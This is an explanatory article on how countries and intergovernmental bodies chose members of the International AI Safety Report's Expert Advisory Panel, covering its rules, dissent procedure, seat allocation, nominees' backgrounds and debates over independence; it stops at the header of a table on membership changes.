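# How countries and intergovernmental bodies nominated the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report

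## The report and the role of its advisory panel

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific literature on general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) and its risks. It summarises evidence for policymakers but does not recommend policies. The UK commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most advanced systems at the time. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work, and an Expert Advisory Panel advises him on the text. Each participating government nominates one panel member, as do the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly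 high-income countries.

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who led the most recent full edition, the report is useful to governments because a clear picture of the risks lets institutions act in proportion to them. But AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their dangers arrives slowly. A government that moves early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

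The report series has changed its name more than once, which can confuse anyone searching for it. The UK government press release that introduced the panel, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, announced a new name, the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The provisional edition of May 2024 had a slightly different title, and the present name dates from January 2025.

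### The editions

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document subtitled "principles and procedures" and dated 1 February 2024, sets out the rules for the report and the panel. The plan at that point was to publish one report in two iterations, the first in the second quarter of 2024 and the second in the fourth. The first appeared on schedule as the interim report, which the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* dates to 17 May 2024. The second appeared a few weeks late, in January 2025.

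By then the series was set to continue beyond the original plan. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of two shorter papers, called Key Updates, in *International AI Safety Report*, explaining that AI was moving too fast for one publication a year. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced the second in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second full report followed on 3 February 2026, with a press release from the Office of the Chair titled *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

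| Edition | Date | Subject | Summit it was meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and technical ways to reduce the risks | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First report | 29 January 2025 | The same ground in full, with new material on open-weight models | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risk | None |
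| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management | None |
| Second report | 3 February 2026 | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities | India, 2026 |

### The groups behind the text

The opening pages of each edition list several groups with similar names. The Chair, Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the report. Under the rules of February 2024, he makes the final decisions on its scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. The writing group drafts the chapters, and the senior advisers, mostly well-known academics, guide the writers. Bengio appoints both groups.

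The Secretariat's staff work at the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The UK government gave the Secretariat the task of forming the panel together with the countries concerned, collating the panel's comments and coordinating the resulting edits. The Secretariat also advises Bengio on whom to appoint as writers. The UK therefore has a role in the daily running of the report that no other government has. In January 2025, the UK government undertook to provide the Secretariat until the report found "a suitable long-term international home".

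The panel is the only group of contributors chosen by governments and intergovernmental bodies. (The UK chose Bengio, but he is responsible for the report as its Chair and does not represent a country.) Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, described the first report as the work of 96 experts. Its contributor pages list the same number: the Chair, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 members of the writing group, 32 senior advisers and 33 panel members. Governments and intergovernmental bodies therefore chose about a third of the experts, but not the people who drafted the text.

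Companies and civil society organisations also read drafts. Bengio excluded companies from the review of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but invited them to take part afterwards. The reviewers of the second report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which are not members of the panel.

The Expert Advisory Panel is easily confused with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate United Nations body. The UN General Assembly appointed that body's 40 members in February 2026, and the UN's *Panel Members* lists Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as the panel's co-chairs. The UN panel has its own mandate, and a government's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel does not automatically sit on it.

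### What a nominee can do

Nominees advise the Chair, Bengio, on the content of the report. Under the rules of February 2024, he chairs at least two panel meetings while each report is in preparation, and panel members give feedback on drafts. Bengio and the Secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus. If the meetings do not produce one, Bengio decides the substance of the disputed point. Panel members then receive a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have the differing view noted in a footnote or appendix to the report.

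The rules do not provide for a vote or for government approval of the text. A nominee who dislikes a paragraph can argue against it in a meeting, object again in writing, and then put the objection on record. The nominee cannot stop publication or make Bengio change the wording.

The panel has sometimes advised early in the process as well as late. In his foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel's members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later commenting on the full draft. For the second report, Bengio and colleagues describe a review with more participants. Outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters, and then the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate".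 By that account, a nominee's comment has no more formal weight than one from OpenAI or the Ada Lovelace Institute. The nominee's additional privileges are meetings with the Chair and recorded dissent.

It is not entirely clear whether the dissent procedure still applies. The provisions on the panel's work cover "the first two iterations of the first report", meaning the interim report and the January 2025 report. The same document calls for a review and an update before any further edition. The UK government's notice on the panel and its rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), has an update log that runs to July 2025, when the second report was already in preparation. The log records only one change, to the list of members. The old rules may have carried over, but the log does not confirm this.

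### The "Differing views" page

The only clear record of this procedure in use is a page headed "Differing views" near the end of the interim report, after the Chair's closing note. A short introduction restates that Bengio and the Secretariat sought consensus, shared a near-final version with the panel, and offered members the option of having any remaining disagreement noted. Two notes follow, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee.

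In his first note, on tone, Seoighe found the report "excessively negative". He granted that it describes the future of AI as undetermined, but thought the language could give readers the impression that the outlook for humanity is bleak whatever anyone does. He worried that the report would be less useful to policymakers who came away with that impression.

In the other note, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover regulatory approaches alongside technical fixes. He also asked for an explanation of how human rights assessments can reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called its absence a significant omission.

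One note is about how the evidence sounds and the other is about what the writers left out. Neither disputes a scientific finding. The page contains no reply from Bengio. The notes appear under Seoighe's own name, followed by "(Ireland)", so it is hard to tell whether they express the opinion of one research administrator or the position of the Irish government.

The page is weak evidence of consensus because it doesn't show why the other 31 members of the interim panel have no entry. Some may have agreed with the text, or at least found nothing worth a formal objection. Others may have had their changes accepted at the draft stage, leaving nothing to note. A nominee with a government job might also be reluctant to have a complaint printed beside their country's name.

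A recorded dissent shows readers a view but does not bind the next edition, and later editions took up Seoighe's requests unevenly. The first report went further than the interim one on several social questions, and its opening pages add that AI is helpful in most of its uses, a remark his first note may or may not have influenced. The second report moved away from his requests on rights. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to emerging risks and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts as subjects. They presented it as a complement to assessments that consider broader concerns such as human rights, and gave the new UN panel as an example. In his foreword, Bengio attributed the narrower scope to "extensive consultation".

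Neither the first nor the second report lists a "Differing views" page in its contents. Some nominees may still have disagreed, since the rules also allow differing views to be recorded in footnotes.

### The disclaimers

Every edition has a disclaimer near the front. In the interim report, the first report and the first Key Update, it states that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported the work. The next sentence describes the report as a synthesis of existing research. Its contents are supposed to be what the literature supports, regardless of who agrees with it, which is why the disclaimer covers even the Chair, who controls the wording.

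The wording changed in November 2025, when the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) stated that the text "does not necessarily represent" governments' views. The second report uses the same phrase. Read literally, the older wording denied that the report expressed any government's view, while the newer wording allows that a government might agree with it. The change may only be tidier drafting. No government takes responsibility for the text in either version.

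The contributor page of the first report described the panel only as the nominees of 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The first Key Update added that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. Both later publications repeat the statement. The report had been neutral on policy from the start, but this statement explicitly extended that neutrality to the nominees. It guards against the inference that a government favours a regulation because its official commented on a chapter about it.

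Publicity for the reports has described the panel's role less precisely. On its web page for the interim report, the UK government described the work as "overseen" by the panel, although its own rules give that job to the Chair. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report presented the second report as "backed by" the panel, which a casual reader could easily take to mean that the nominating governments approved it. By contrast, the UK government assured readers of the first report that there was no government influence over its content. That is too strong if it means that no official affected any of the text, since some nominees work in ministries and all of them could comment on drafts. It is accurate if it means that governments did not control the content, because the writers and the Chair decided what to do with the comments.

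### What a nomination commits a government to

By naming someone, a government agrees to take part in the review. It provides a person who is expected to read drafts and attend meetings, and it lets its name appear among the participants. In return, it gets an early look at the text and a chance to influence it. Beyond reviewing, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notes in its list of members that the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This soft duty to publicise the findings fits a little awkwardly with the later insistence on technical feedback, though a nominee can circulate a scientific review without vouching for all of it.

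Nominating a panel member does not commit governments to the report's findings or to any law or policy based on them. Governments also do not have to keep nominating people. The rules call for a review of the membership after each AI summit, and the second report lists no nominee from the United States.

Governments that want to praise the report have done so in ministerial forewords, which are political statements by named ministers. A UK minister has signed one in each of the three main editions. Ministers from South Korea and India, each the host of the next summit, wrote separate forewords for the interim report and the second report respectively. The French and British ministers signed a joint foreword to the first report ahead of the summit in Paris. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, was speaking for his government when he wrote in the second report that AI safety in the Global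 South depends on fair access to computing power and data, a role that India's nominee to the panel, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, did not have.

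## How a seat is created and filled

The Secretariat approaches a country or intergovernmental body that has a claim to a seat, the country or body names one person, and that person joins the panel. The UK government's rules of February 2024 cover this process in a few sentences. Under these rules, the Secretariat forms the panel "by working closely with the appropriate nations", whose nominations determine who takes part. The only indication of which nations are appropriate is a reference to the Bletchley summit, and the UK has described the link to that summit in several ways.

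### Who is entitled to a seat

In a speech six days before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the UK's Prime Minister, proposed the panel, which would be "nominated by the countries and organisations attending" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

By the end of the summit on 2 November, the terms were looser. In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government promised representatives from "countries attending the Summit and other partner countries". *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the UK government, as summit chair, published the same day, mentioned only "participating countries". Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that "every country has committed to nominate experts". The Independent reported this as one expert per country, which proved correct.

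The February 2024 rules gave seats to nations "present" at Bletchley. A UK government press release from the same day used the word "invited" instead, as does the July 2025 list of members.

The choice of word matters because the summit's invitees, its attendees and the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement on AI risks, were not all the same countries. Mexico and New Zealand both have seats on the panel. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes New Zealand but not Mexico in its list of governments that had confirmed their attendance. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) originally listed neither among the countries behind the declaration.

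| List | Countries, counting the UK | Mexico | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attendees, 31 October 2023 | 28 | No | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 | No | No (joined October 2024) |
| Statement on the planned report, 2 November 2023 | 29 | Yes | No |
| Panel members, July 2025 | 30 | Yes | Yes |

New Zealand told the UK that it would attend the Bletchley summit but sent nobody. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) gives its absence as the reason it did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. The country had held an election in October and was still waiting for a new government. *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI*, from ITP, a New Zealand association of technology professionals, raised this as a possible explanation. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October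 2024, almost nine months after the UK unveiled the panel. The announcement by Collins, the minister responsible, *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, did not mention the panel.

It is unclear why Mexico is listed in the statement of 2 November but not in the declaration. Both documents end with a list under the words "The countries represented were", and the lists are otherwise identical. Perhaps Mexico's delegation took part only on the second day, or perhaps Mexico supported the report but did not want to sign the declaration. Its absence from the attendee list proves little, because Chile signed and is missing from that list too. Saqib Bhatti, then a UK technology minister, later told Parliament that the attendee list showed who had confirmed before the summit, and promised a more detailed list "in due course" (Bhatti, 2024, *AI Safety Summit*).

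So "present" is wrong for New Zealand. When the UK launched the panel, Bengio and the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also wrongly equated it with the countries that agreed the declaration. "Invited" can cover both countries and is probably the most accurate of the official terms, while "other partner countries" is vague enough to cover any country.

Outsiders cannot easily check which countries were invited, though. In November 2023 a member of parliament asked the government to publish the lists of invitees and attendees. *AI Safety Summit* (Bhatti, 2023), the government's reply, pointed only to the list of attendees. The July 2025 page refers to "the 30 nations that were invited", which suggests there were no others, but the 30 include the UK, which hosted the summit. The UK may also have invited countries that never took up a seat. "Invited" may be a description that happens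 to fit the countries already on the panel rather than a rule that somebody used to choose them.

The latest wording drops the test and does not mention Bletchley. The contributor page of the second report, Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes representatives from "over 30 countries and international organisations". It names 29 countries and three organisations after the word "including", so the list may not be complete.

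### From 31 to 33

The rules of February 2024 provide for "31 nominated representatives from each nation present at the Bletchley Summit", plus one from the UN. This must mean one person from each of 31 participants, not 31 from each nation, so there are 32 seats including the UN's. The press release of the same day also gives a total of 32 people, from 30 nations, the EU and the UN.

The EU is therefore one of the 31 "nations". This is less odd than it looks, since a note in the Bletchley documents extends the word "countries" to international organisations acting within their own legal powers. The full count runs as follows:

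- 28 countries that signed the declaration at the summit
- plus Mexico and New Zealand, which makes 30 countries
- plus the EU, which makes the 31 representatives in the rules
- plus the UN, which makes 32 seats
- plus the OECD, which makes 33

The statement of 2 November lists 29 countries and the EU as represented, a total of 30. The rules' figure of 31 is possible only if New Zealand is counted as present, perhaps because the figure came from the list of countries that had said they would come.

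The OECD joined the panel later. When the interim report came out in May 2024, the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* described a panel from 30 nations, the UN and the EU. By January 2025, the first report's contributor list included the OECD. The UK government's notice on the panel lists the OECD but doesn't explain why it has a seat, and the rules linked from the notice still provide only for the 31 representatives and the UN.

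The OECD's seat may have come out of the membership review due after the Seoul summit of May 2024, the only summit between the interim report and the first report. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three multilateral organisations as participants, the European Commission, the OECD and the UN, and they match the three intergovernmental seats on the panel. Attendance at Bletchley does not explain the addition, because the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the Global Partnership on AI were there as well as the OECD, and none of them has a seat. The link to Seoul is only an inference, because the UK has not published a reason.

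The rules also do not specify who conducts the review after a summit, or whether it covers which countries have seats, which people fill them, or both. The Seoul summit could hardly have added a country, because all the signatories of its ministerial statement, including Mexico and New Zealand, already had seats. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists them. The Paris summit of February 2025 drew many more governments, but five months later the panel still had the same 30 countries, and the UK still defined them as those invited to Bletchley.

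### What the rules ask of a nominee

Once a country has a seat, its government can name more or less anyone it likes, because the rules set no qualifications. A nominee does not need a computer science degree, a publication record or independence from the government that chose them. There is also no fixed term, no deadline for naming someone and no procedure for replacing a person who leaves.

Some general principles in the same document bear on the choice. The process should include experts "across a breadth of views" and, where relevant, people of diverse backgrounds, and the reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. But these principles apply to the work as a whole. The rules require Bengio to follow them when he appoints writers and senior advisers, but don't require governments to follow them when they choose panel members. A government would struggle to meet such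 a requirement anyway, since it fills one seat and has no say over the other 32.

Neither the Chair nor the Secretariat has a veto over nominees. The rules leave some matters to the Chair, but the panel's membership is not one of them. Secretariat staff may well discuss possible names privately with a government while "working closely" with it.

The UK has not explained why it gave the Chair no veto over nominees. One likely reason is that governments would value a seat less if a Chair whom the UK had picked could reject their choice. The Chinese government, for example, might have been reluctant to submit a name for approval. The lack of a veto also matters less to Bengio than it would if the panel voted, because he decides the text himself when members disagree.

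Only a country can fill its own seat. Australia and the Philippines had empty seats in July 2025, but the UK government's list from that month still included them, with "Awaiting nomination" in place of a name.

### How governments chose at home

The rules do not specify how governments should choose their nominees, and governments have published very little about how they did so. Most of the available information comes from the nominees' employers, who had little reason to describe the selection process when they announced the honour.

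The fullest account of how a country filled its seat comes from Brazil. *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025), an article in the University of São Paulo's newspaper, Jornal da USP, reports that the UK asked each country at the summit to appoint an expert. Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation then invited André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the university, at the end of 2023. The article attributes the invitation to his expertise in the area and mentions no other candidates, so it does not show whether the ministry compared several people or invited someone it already knew.

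A minister also made the decision in Australia. *Bronwyn Fox*, a profile on the University of New South Wales website, says the Minister for Science and Industry appointed Fox in October 2023. Fox, a materials scientist, was then chief scientist of the national research agency, CSIRO. The date is surprisingly early, since Sunak did not publicly propose the panel until 26 October and the other governments agreed to it on 2 November. The UK may have sounded out Australia in advance, or the profile may have the month wrong. For the second report, the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* names Liming Zhu of CSIRO's data science arm as Australia's representative but does not describe how the government chose him.

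Germany's nominee was Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). DFKI's press release, *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit*, attributes his appointment to the German government but does not identify a ministry. Nuria Oliver directs ELLIS Alicante, a private research foundation. Her colleague de Miguel introduced her as Spain's representative in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* but did not state who had appointed her.

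In India, the government's AI portal, IndiaAI, reprinted most of the UK press release but did not explain how India chose its panel member, Balaraman Ravindran. A biography from HCSS, a Dutch security think tank, lists him as a member of the Indian government's advisory group on AI regulation and of its task force on defence uses of AI, and as chair of a national task force on AI and cybersecurity. These roles make it plausible that officials approached him directly, but the biography does not confirm that they did.

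None of these five governments appears to have published selection criteria, a shortlist or a call for applications. Chile and Mexico seem to have published no account of their choice at all. Some of the five may have run a careful search in private, but outsiders can't tell whether a government did that or chose someone with a single phone call.

### Two other ways to choose experts

The UN used a much more open method for its own scientific panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 for qualified people from any country. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The General Assembly appointed 40 of them on the Secretary-General's recommendation.

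The UN also published its criteria, which required candidates to have outstanding expertise in AI or a related field. Selection then took account of the mix of disciplines, the balance between regions and between men and women, and the inclusion of people from developing countries. No more than two members could have the same nationality. A single selector filling 40 places can aim for that balance in a way that 30 governments filling one place each cannot. The UN's members also serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

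Governments still had some influence. The UN gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states, though the FAQ does not give the number of successful applicants who had such support. The General Assembly, which is made up of governments, made the appointments. The two methods can also lead to the same person. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* includes Ravindran among the 40.

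Sunak cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science, as his inspiration for the AI report. For each assessment, the IPCC asks governments and accredited observer organisations to nominate authors. A bureau of scientists elected by member governments then selects from those names and can add other experts. It looks for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier assessments.

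Anyone nominated to the Expert Advisory Panel therefore becomes a member, whereas an IPCC nominee is only a candidate until the bureau makes its selection. The comparison is imperfect because the IPCC's bureau is choosing writers. Bengio selects the writers of the AI report, and the rules give governments no formal right to propose names to him.

The AI panel more closely resembles the IPCC's plenary, the meeting of its member governments. Each government picks its own plenary delegates, and no bureau screens them, much as each government picks its own nominee to the AI panel. But IPCC delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the AI panel's members can only advise.

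## Scientists, civil servants and others among the nominees

Because the rules set no qualifications, governments nominated people with very different jobs. The contributor pages of the first report, by Bengio and colleagues, list an employer or office for each of the 33 panel members, which gives a rough picture of the panel's makeup in January 2025.

The table is based only on each nominee's printed entry, not on their training, past career or other jobs. Government science advisers have their own row because they are both scientists and public servants. Four nominees are in the last row because their entries don't show whether they work in research, for the state or in industry.

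| Printed post | Nominees | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry or state agency | 13 | France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United States |
| University or research institute | 8 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain |
| Company | 3 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines |
| Intergovernmental body | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
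| Government science adviser | 2 | Canada, United Kingdom |
| Borderline | 4 | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |

Staff of ministries and state agencies are the largest group. Together with the two science advisers, they make up half of the 30 people countries nominated. Academics and institute researchers make up about a quarter of the whole panel.

Whether a country named an academic or someone in government has no obvious link to its wealth or political system. Brazil, China, India, Australia, Germany and Spain named academics, while the United States, France, Italy, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia named people in government. The Chinese and American choices differ less than this suggests, because China's nominee works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state institution.

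### What changes under a different rule

The first report lists New Zealand's nominee, Gill Jolly, only under her ministry, so she counts as ministry staff. The UK government's list of July 2025 gives fuller titles and lists her as the ministry's Chief Science Advisor. With that title she counts as an adviser, which changes the totals to 3 advisers and 12 officials.

The borderline cases are harder to place:

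- Indonesia's Hammam Riza heads KORIKA, whose full name, Collaborative Research and Industrial Innovation in Artificial Intelligence, covers both research and industry.
- Haroon Sheikh is a research fellow at the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy, where scholars advise the government.
- Crystal Rugege runs Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, but the interim report placed her at a "National Center for AI and Innovation Policy", which sounds more like a public body.
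- Oleksii Molchanovskyi chairs an expert committee on AI in Ukraine, and a committee chairmanship doesn't show who employs him.

Seven people, these four and the three science advisers, could therefore be classified as either scientists or officials. If all seven count as scientists, there are 15 scientists and 12 officials, and if all seven count as officials, there are 8 scientists and 19 officials. Scientists outnumber officials only if at least six of the seven are counted as scientists, so the finding that officials were the larger group is fairly secure, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the seven are classified.

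Some nominees also changed jobs between reports. The interim report of May 2024 lists Andrea Monti, the Italian nominee, under the University of Chieti-Pescara, while the first report lists him as a legal expert for a government undersecretary. A count based on the interim report would put him with the academics, although he is a lawyer with the same knowledge of AI in either post. Australia's Bronwyn Fox moved from the national research agency, CSIRO, to the University of New South Wales.

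Classifying people by their education would make the groups even harder to separate. Bengio included academic titles in the interim report's contributor list, and seven of the 13 officials have "Dr" before their names: those from Ireland, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. But titles are a poor guide to education, since the list has none for the Brazilian and Chilean nominees, who both work at universities.

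The printed posts are not wholly reliable. The July 2025 list describes South Korea's Kyoung Mu Lee as technical adviser to a "Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy". This is almost certainly a copying error, since Nigeria's nominee has the same post, word for word. The table follows the first report, which lists Lee at Seoul National University.

### Five careers

Individual nominees give a better sense of the variety than the totals do.

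- **China:** Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the team that published the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles in 2019 and has served on a UN advisory body on AI.
- **Japan:** Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, is best known for the robot dog AIBO and the robot football contest RoboCup.
- **Canada:** Mona Nemer, the country's Chief Science Advisor since 2017, is a molecular geneticist who made her name with research on the heart.
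- **Singapore:** Denise Wong, a regulator, led work on a law against online harms before taking charge of AI governance policy, according to a biography on a government conference site, SCAI's *Denise Wong* (2025).
- **Türkiye:** Ahmet Halit Hatip is Director General of European Union and Foreign Relations at the Ministry of Industry and Technology, a job in international relations more than in computing.

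Wong had been deputy commissioner of the country's data protection regulator since July 2023. She became its commissioner on 1 April 2026 and still oversees AI governance policy, according to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026).

Not every scientist on the panel is an AI scientist. Kitano, in the company row, has spent far more of his career on AI than Nemer has, and Wong probably knows more than either of them about writing rules for it. Wong's knowledge is relevant because the report also covers how developers and governments manage risks, and a regulator may have more to offer on that subject than a geneticist.

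Kitano's place on the panel is also in tension with Bengio's decision to exclude companies from reviewing the interim report. The panel that commented on the full draft included Kitano of Sony, Dominic Ligot of the Philippine firm CirroLytix and José Ramón López Portillo of Mexico, whose affiliation at the time was Q Element. The exclusion apparently did not apply to people from companies if a government had nominated them. None of the three worked for a leading developer of general-purpose AI, so the conflict was milder than it would have been with someone from OpenAI or Google.

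### Political backing

People disagree about whether it is good for a scientific review to have so many officials among its advisers. Most of the published argument is about the new UN panel, but much of it also applies to the Expert Advisory Panel.

The fullest case for involving officials comes from Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper that grew out of an expert workshop in July 2024. They argue that scientific rigour alone doesn't win political acceptance, and that policymakers who take part in drafting are more likely to treat the findings as a legitimate basis for action. They also see value in the process of reaching agreement, because the same people go on to work on domestic policy and in other international negotiations. Their main example is the IPCC, where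 governments' approval of the summary makes it easier to carry the findings into national policies.

Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) that governments accept an institution as legitimate when it seems to respond to their priorities and to understand the circumstances in which they make policy. Oweke adds that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments may produce findings that no policymaker can use.

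Nominating an official can put draft chapters directly in front of a policymaker, as it does with Wong, who is responsible for Singapore's AI policy. A professor who reads the same chapters usually has to find someone in a ministry who will listen, although some already have that access, as India's Balaraman Ravindran does through his seats on government advisory groups. An official such as Hatip, a head of foreign relations, may also be some distance from the people who write his country's AI rules.

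### Independence

The argument against nominating officials draws on the same experience with climate science. Pouget and colleagues warn that policymakers can slow a report down and dilute its findings by bringing political interests into the drafting. They see the greatest danger where the evidence is most uncertain, such as in judging how likely a future scenario is, because uncertainty leaves more room to bargain over wording. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

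That warning applies with some force to AI, since much of the debate is about systems that do not exist yet. The second report has a section on capabilities by 2030, and Bengio writes in the foreword that the report draws on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios. The OECD thus supplied some of the report's evidence and also had a nominee among the reviewers. This kind of overlap worries people who want a clear line between governments and science, though it isn't improper.

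Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed an expert committee for the UN that would exclude anyone who currently works for a government or a company, or who earns significant consulting income from either. Former employees could still join. The same rule would exclude at least 18 of the 33 nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel of January 2025: the 13 officials, the two science advisers and the three from companies.

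But the comparison is a little unfair, because the expert committee in that proposal would write the UN report. Morse and colleagues put governments on a separate council of 40 member states. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, and a two-thirds majority could change the text. The Expert Advisory Panel is more like this council than the expert committee, except that its members can record dissent but cannot change the text.

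The best reply from the panel's defenders is that the writers of the first report, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content", according to Bengio and colleagues. An official can ask for a softer sentence but, unlike a government at the IPCC, cannot insist on one. Bengio also wrote in both the interim and the first report that the UK's agreement to the scientists' complete independence was important to him.

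The reply addresses the fear of a veto, but it doesn't rule out less direct influence. Writers who want governments to take the report seriously may soften a passage after a ministry objects to it. The Secretariat does not appear to have published the panel's comments or the drafts they refer to, so outsiders can't check whether this has happened.

The writers' control also weakens the case for having officials on the panel. According to Pouget and colleagues, governments accept findings because they helped to produce them. Officials have less reason to defend a report at home if its writers are free to ignore their comments. The panel's design therefore gives up little scientific independence but probably gains only modest political support. That seems a sensible trade-off for a report on a fast-moving subject, but an advisory panel should not be expected to give the report the authority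 that the IPCC gets from line-by-line approval.

Pouget and colleagues wanted to divide the work between two bodies. The UN would produce a broad report with deep involvement from governments. A separate group of independent academics would continue the annual review of advanced AI, with policymakers confined to tasks such as endorsing the list of questions. (One of the paper's authors, Kwan Yee Ng, was also in the interim report's writing group.)

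The UN chose experts who serve in a personal capacity, while government nominees still comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley.

Governments' nominees to the Expert Advisory Panel do not obviously match the position they took at the UN. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that these countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating the UN's experts, and that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Yet the United States, France, Italy and Switzerland all gave their places on the panel to officials. They may have thought that officials do less harm as advisers than as authors.

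Independence from industry is a separate problem. By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main job at a large US technology firm. Three of the Expert Advisory Panel's 33 nominees worked for companies, but none for a large US technology firm.

The first report's contributor pages give only one affiliation for each nominee, however, so they do not show every interest. Kitano is listed only under Sony, though he also heads a research institute in systems biology and holds a university chair. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call for full declarations of interests from every member of the UN panel.

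### Whether officials and scientists behaved differently

The only named dissents on record are two notes by Ciarán Seoighe, an official at Ireland's research funding agency. His complaint about the report's negative tone fits the suspicion that officials push for gentler language, but his request for more on human rights is evidence against it.

In an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), Seoighe later called himself a conduit between the report and Ireland's AI experts, and named the academics Barry O'Sullivan, Susan Leavy and Alan Smeaton. He said that experts in Ireland had been especially vocal about human rights, and that the team in the UK dealt with their objections in later drafts. So at least part of what looks like an official's dissent came from university researchers.

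Ireland may have contributed more than comments. Leavy, who works on AI ethics at University College Dublin, is not listed as a contributor to the interim report, but the first report lists her as a senior adviser. (Seoighe remembered her as part of the core writing group, though the report does not list her there.) It is unclear whether he recommended her. If he did, an official helped bring another scientist into the project.

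One man's notes can't show how officials behave as a group, and none of the academics on the interim panel left a dissent to compare them with. Comparing the two groups would need each nominee's comments on the drafts and the writers' responses. Tucker and colleagues have asked the UN panel to publish such records. If the Secretariat published its own, readers could see whether nominees from ministries asked for softer wording more often than those from universities, and how often the writers agreed.

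## How the membership changed from 2024 to 2026

Five published lists show who was on the panel at different times. The UK government issued one in February 2024 and a revised one in July 2025, and the interim, first and second reports each include their own. Twenty-four of the 33 seats had the same nominee throughout, and the other nine had two each, for a total of 42 people.

The table shows only the nine seats that changed. "Inferred" marks a nominee whom the second report names without printing a country beside the name.

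| Seat | Feb 2024 | May 2024 | Jan 2025 | July 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
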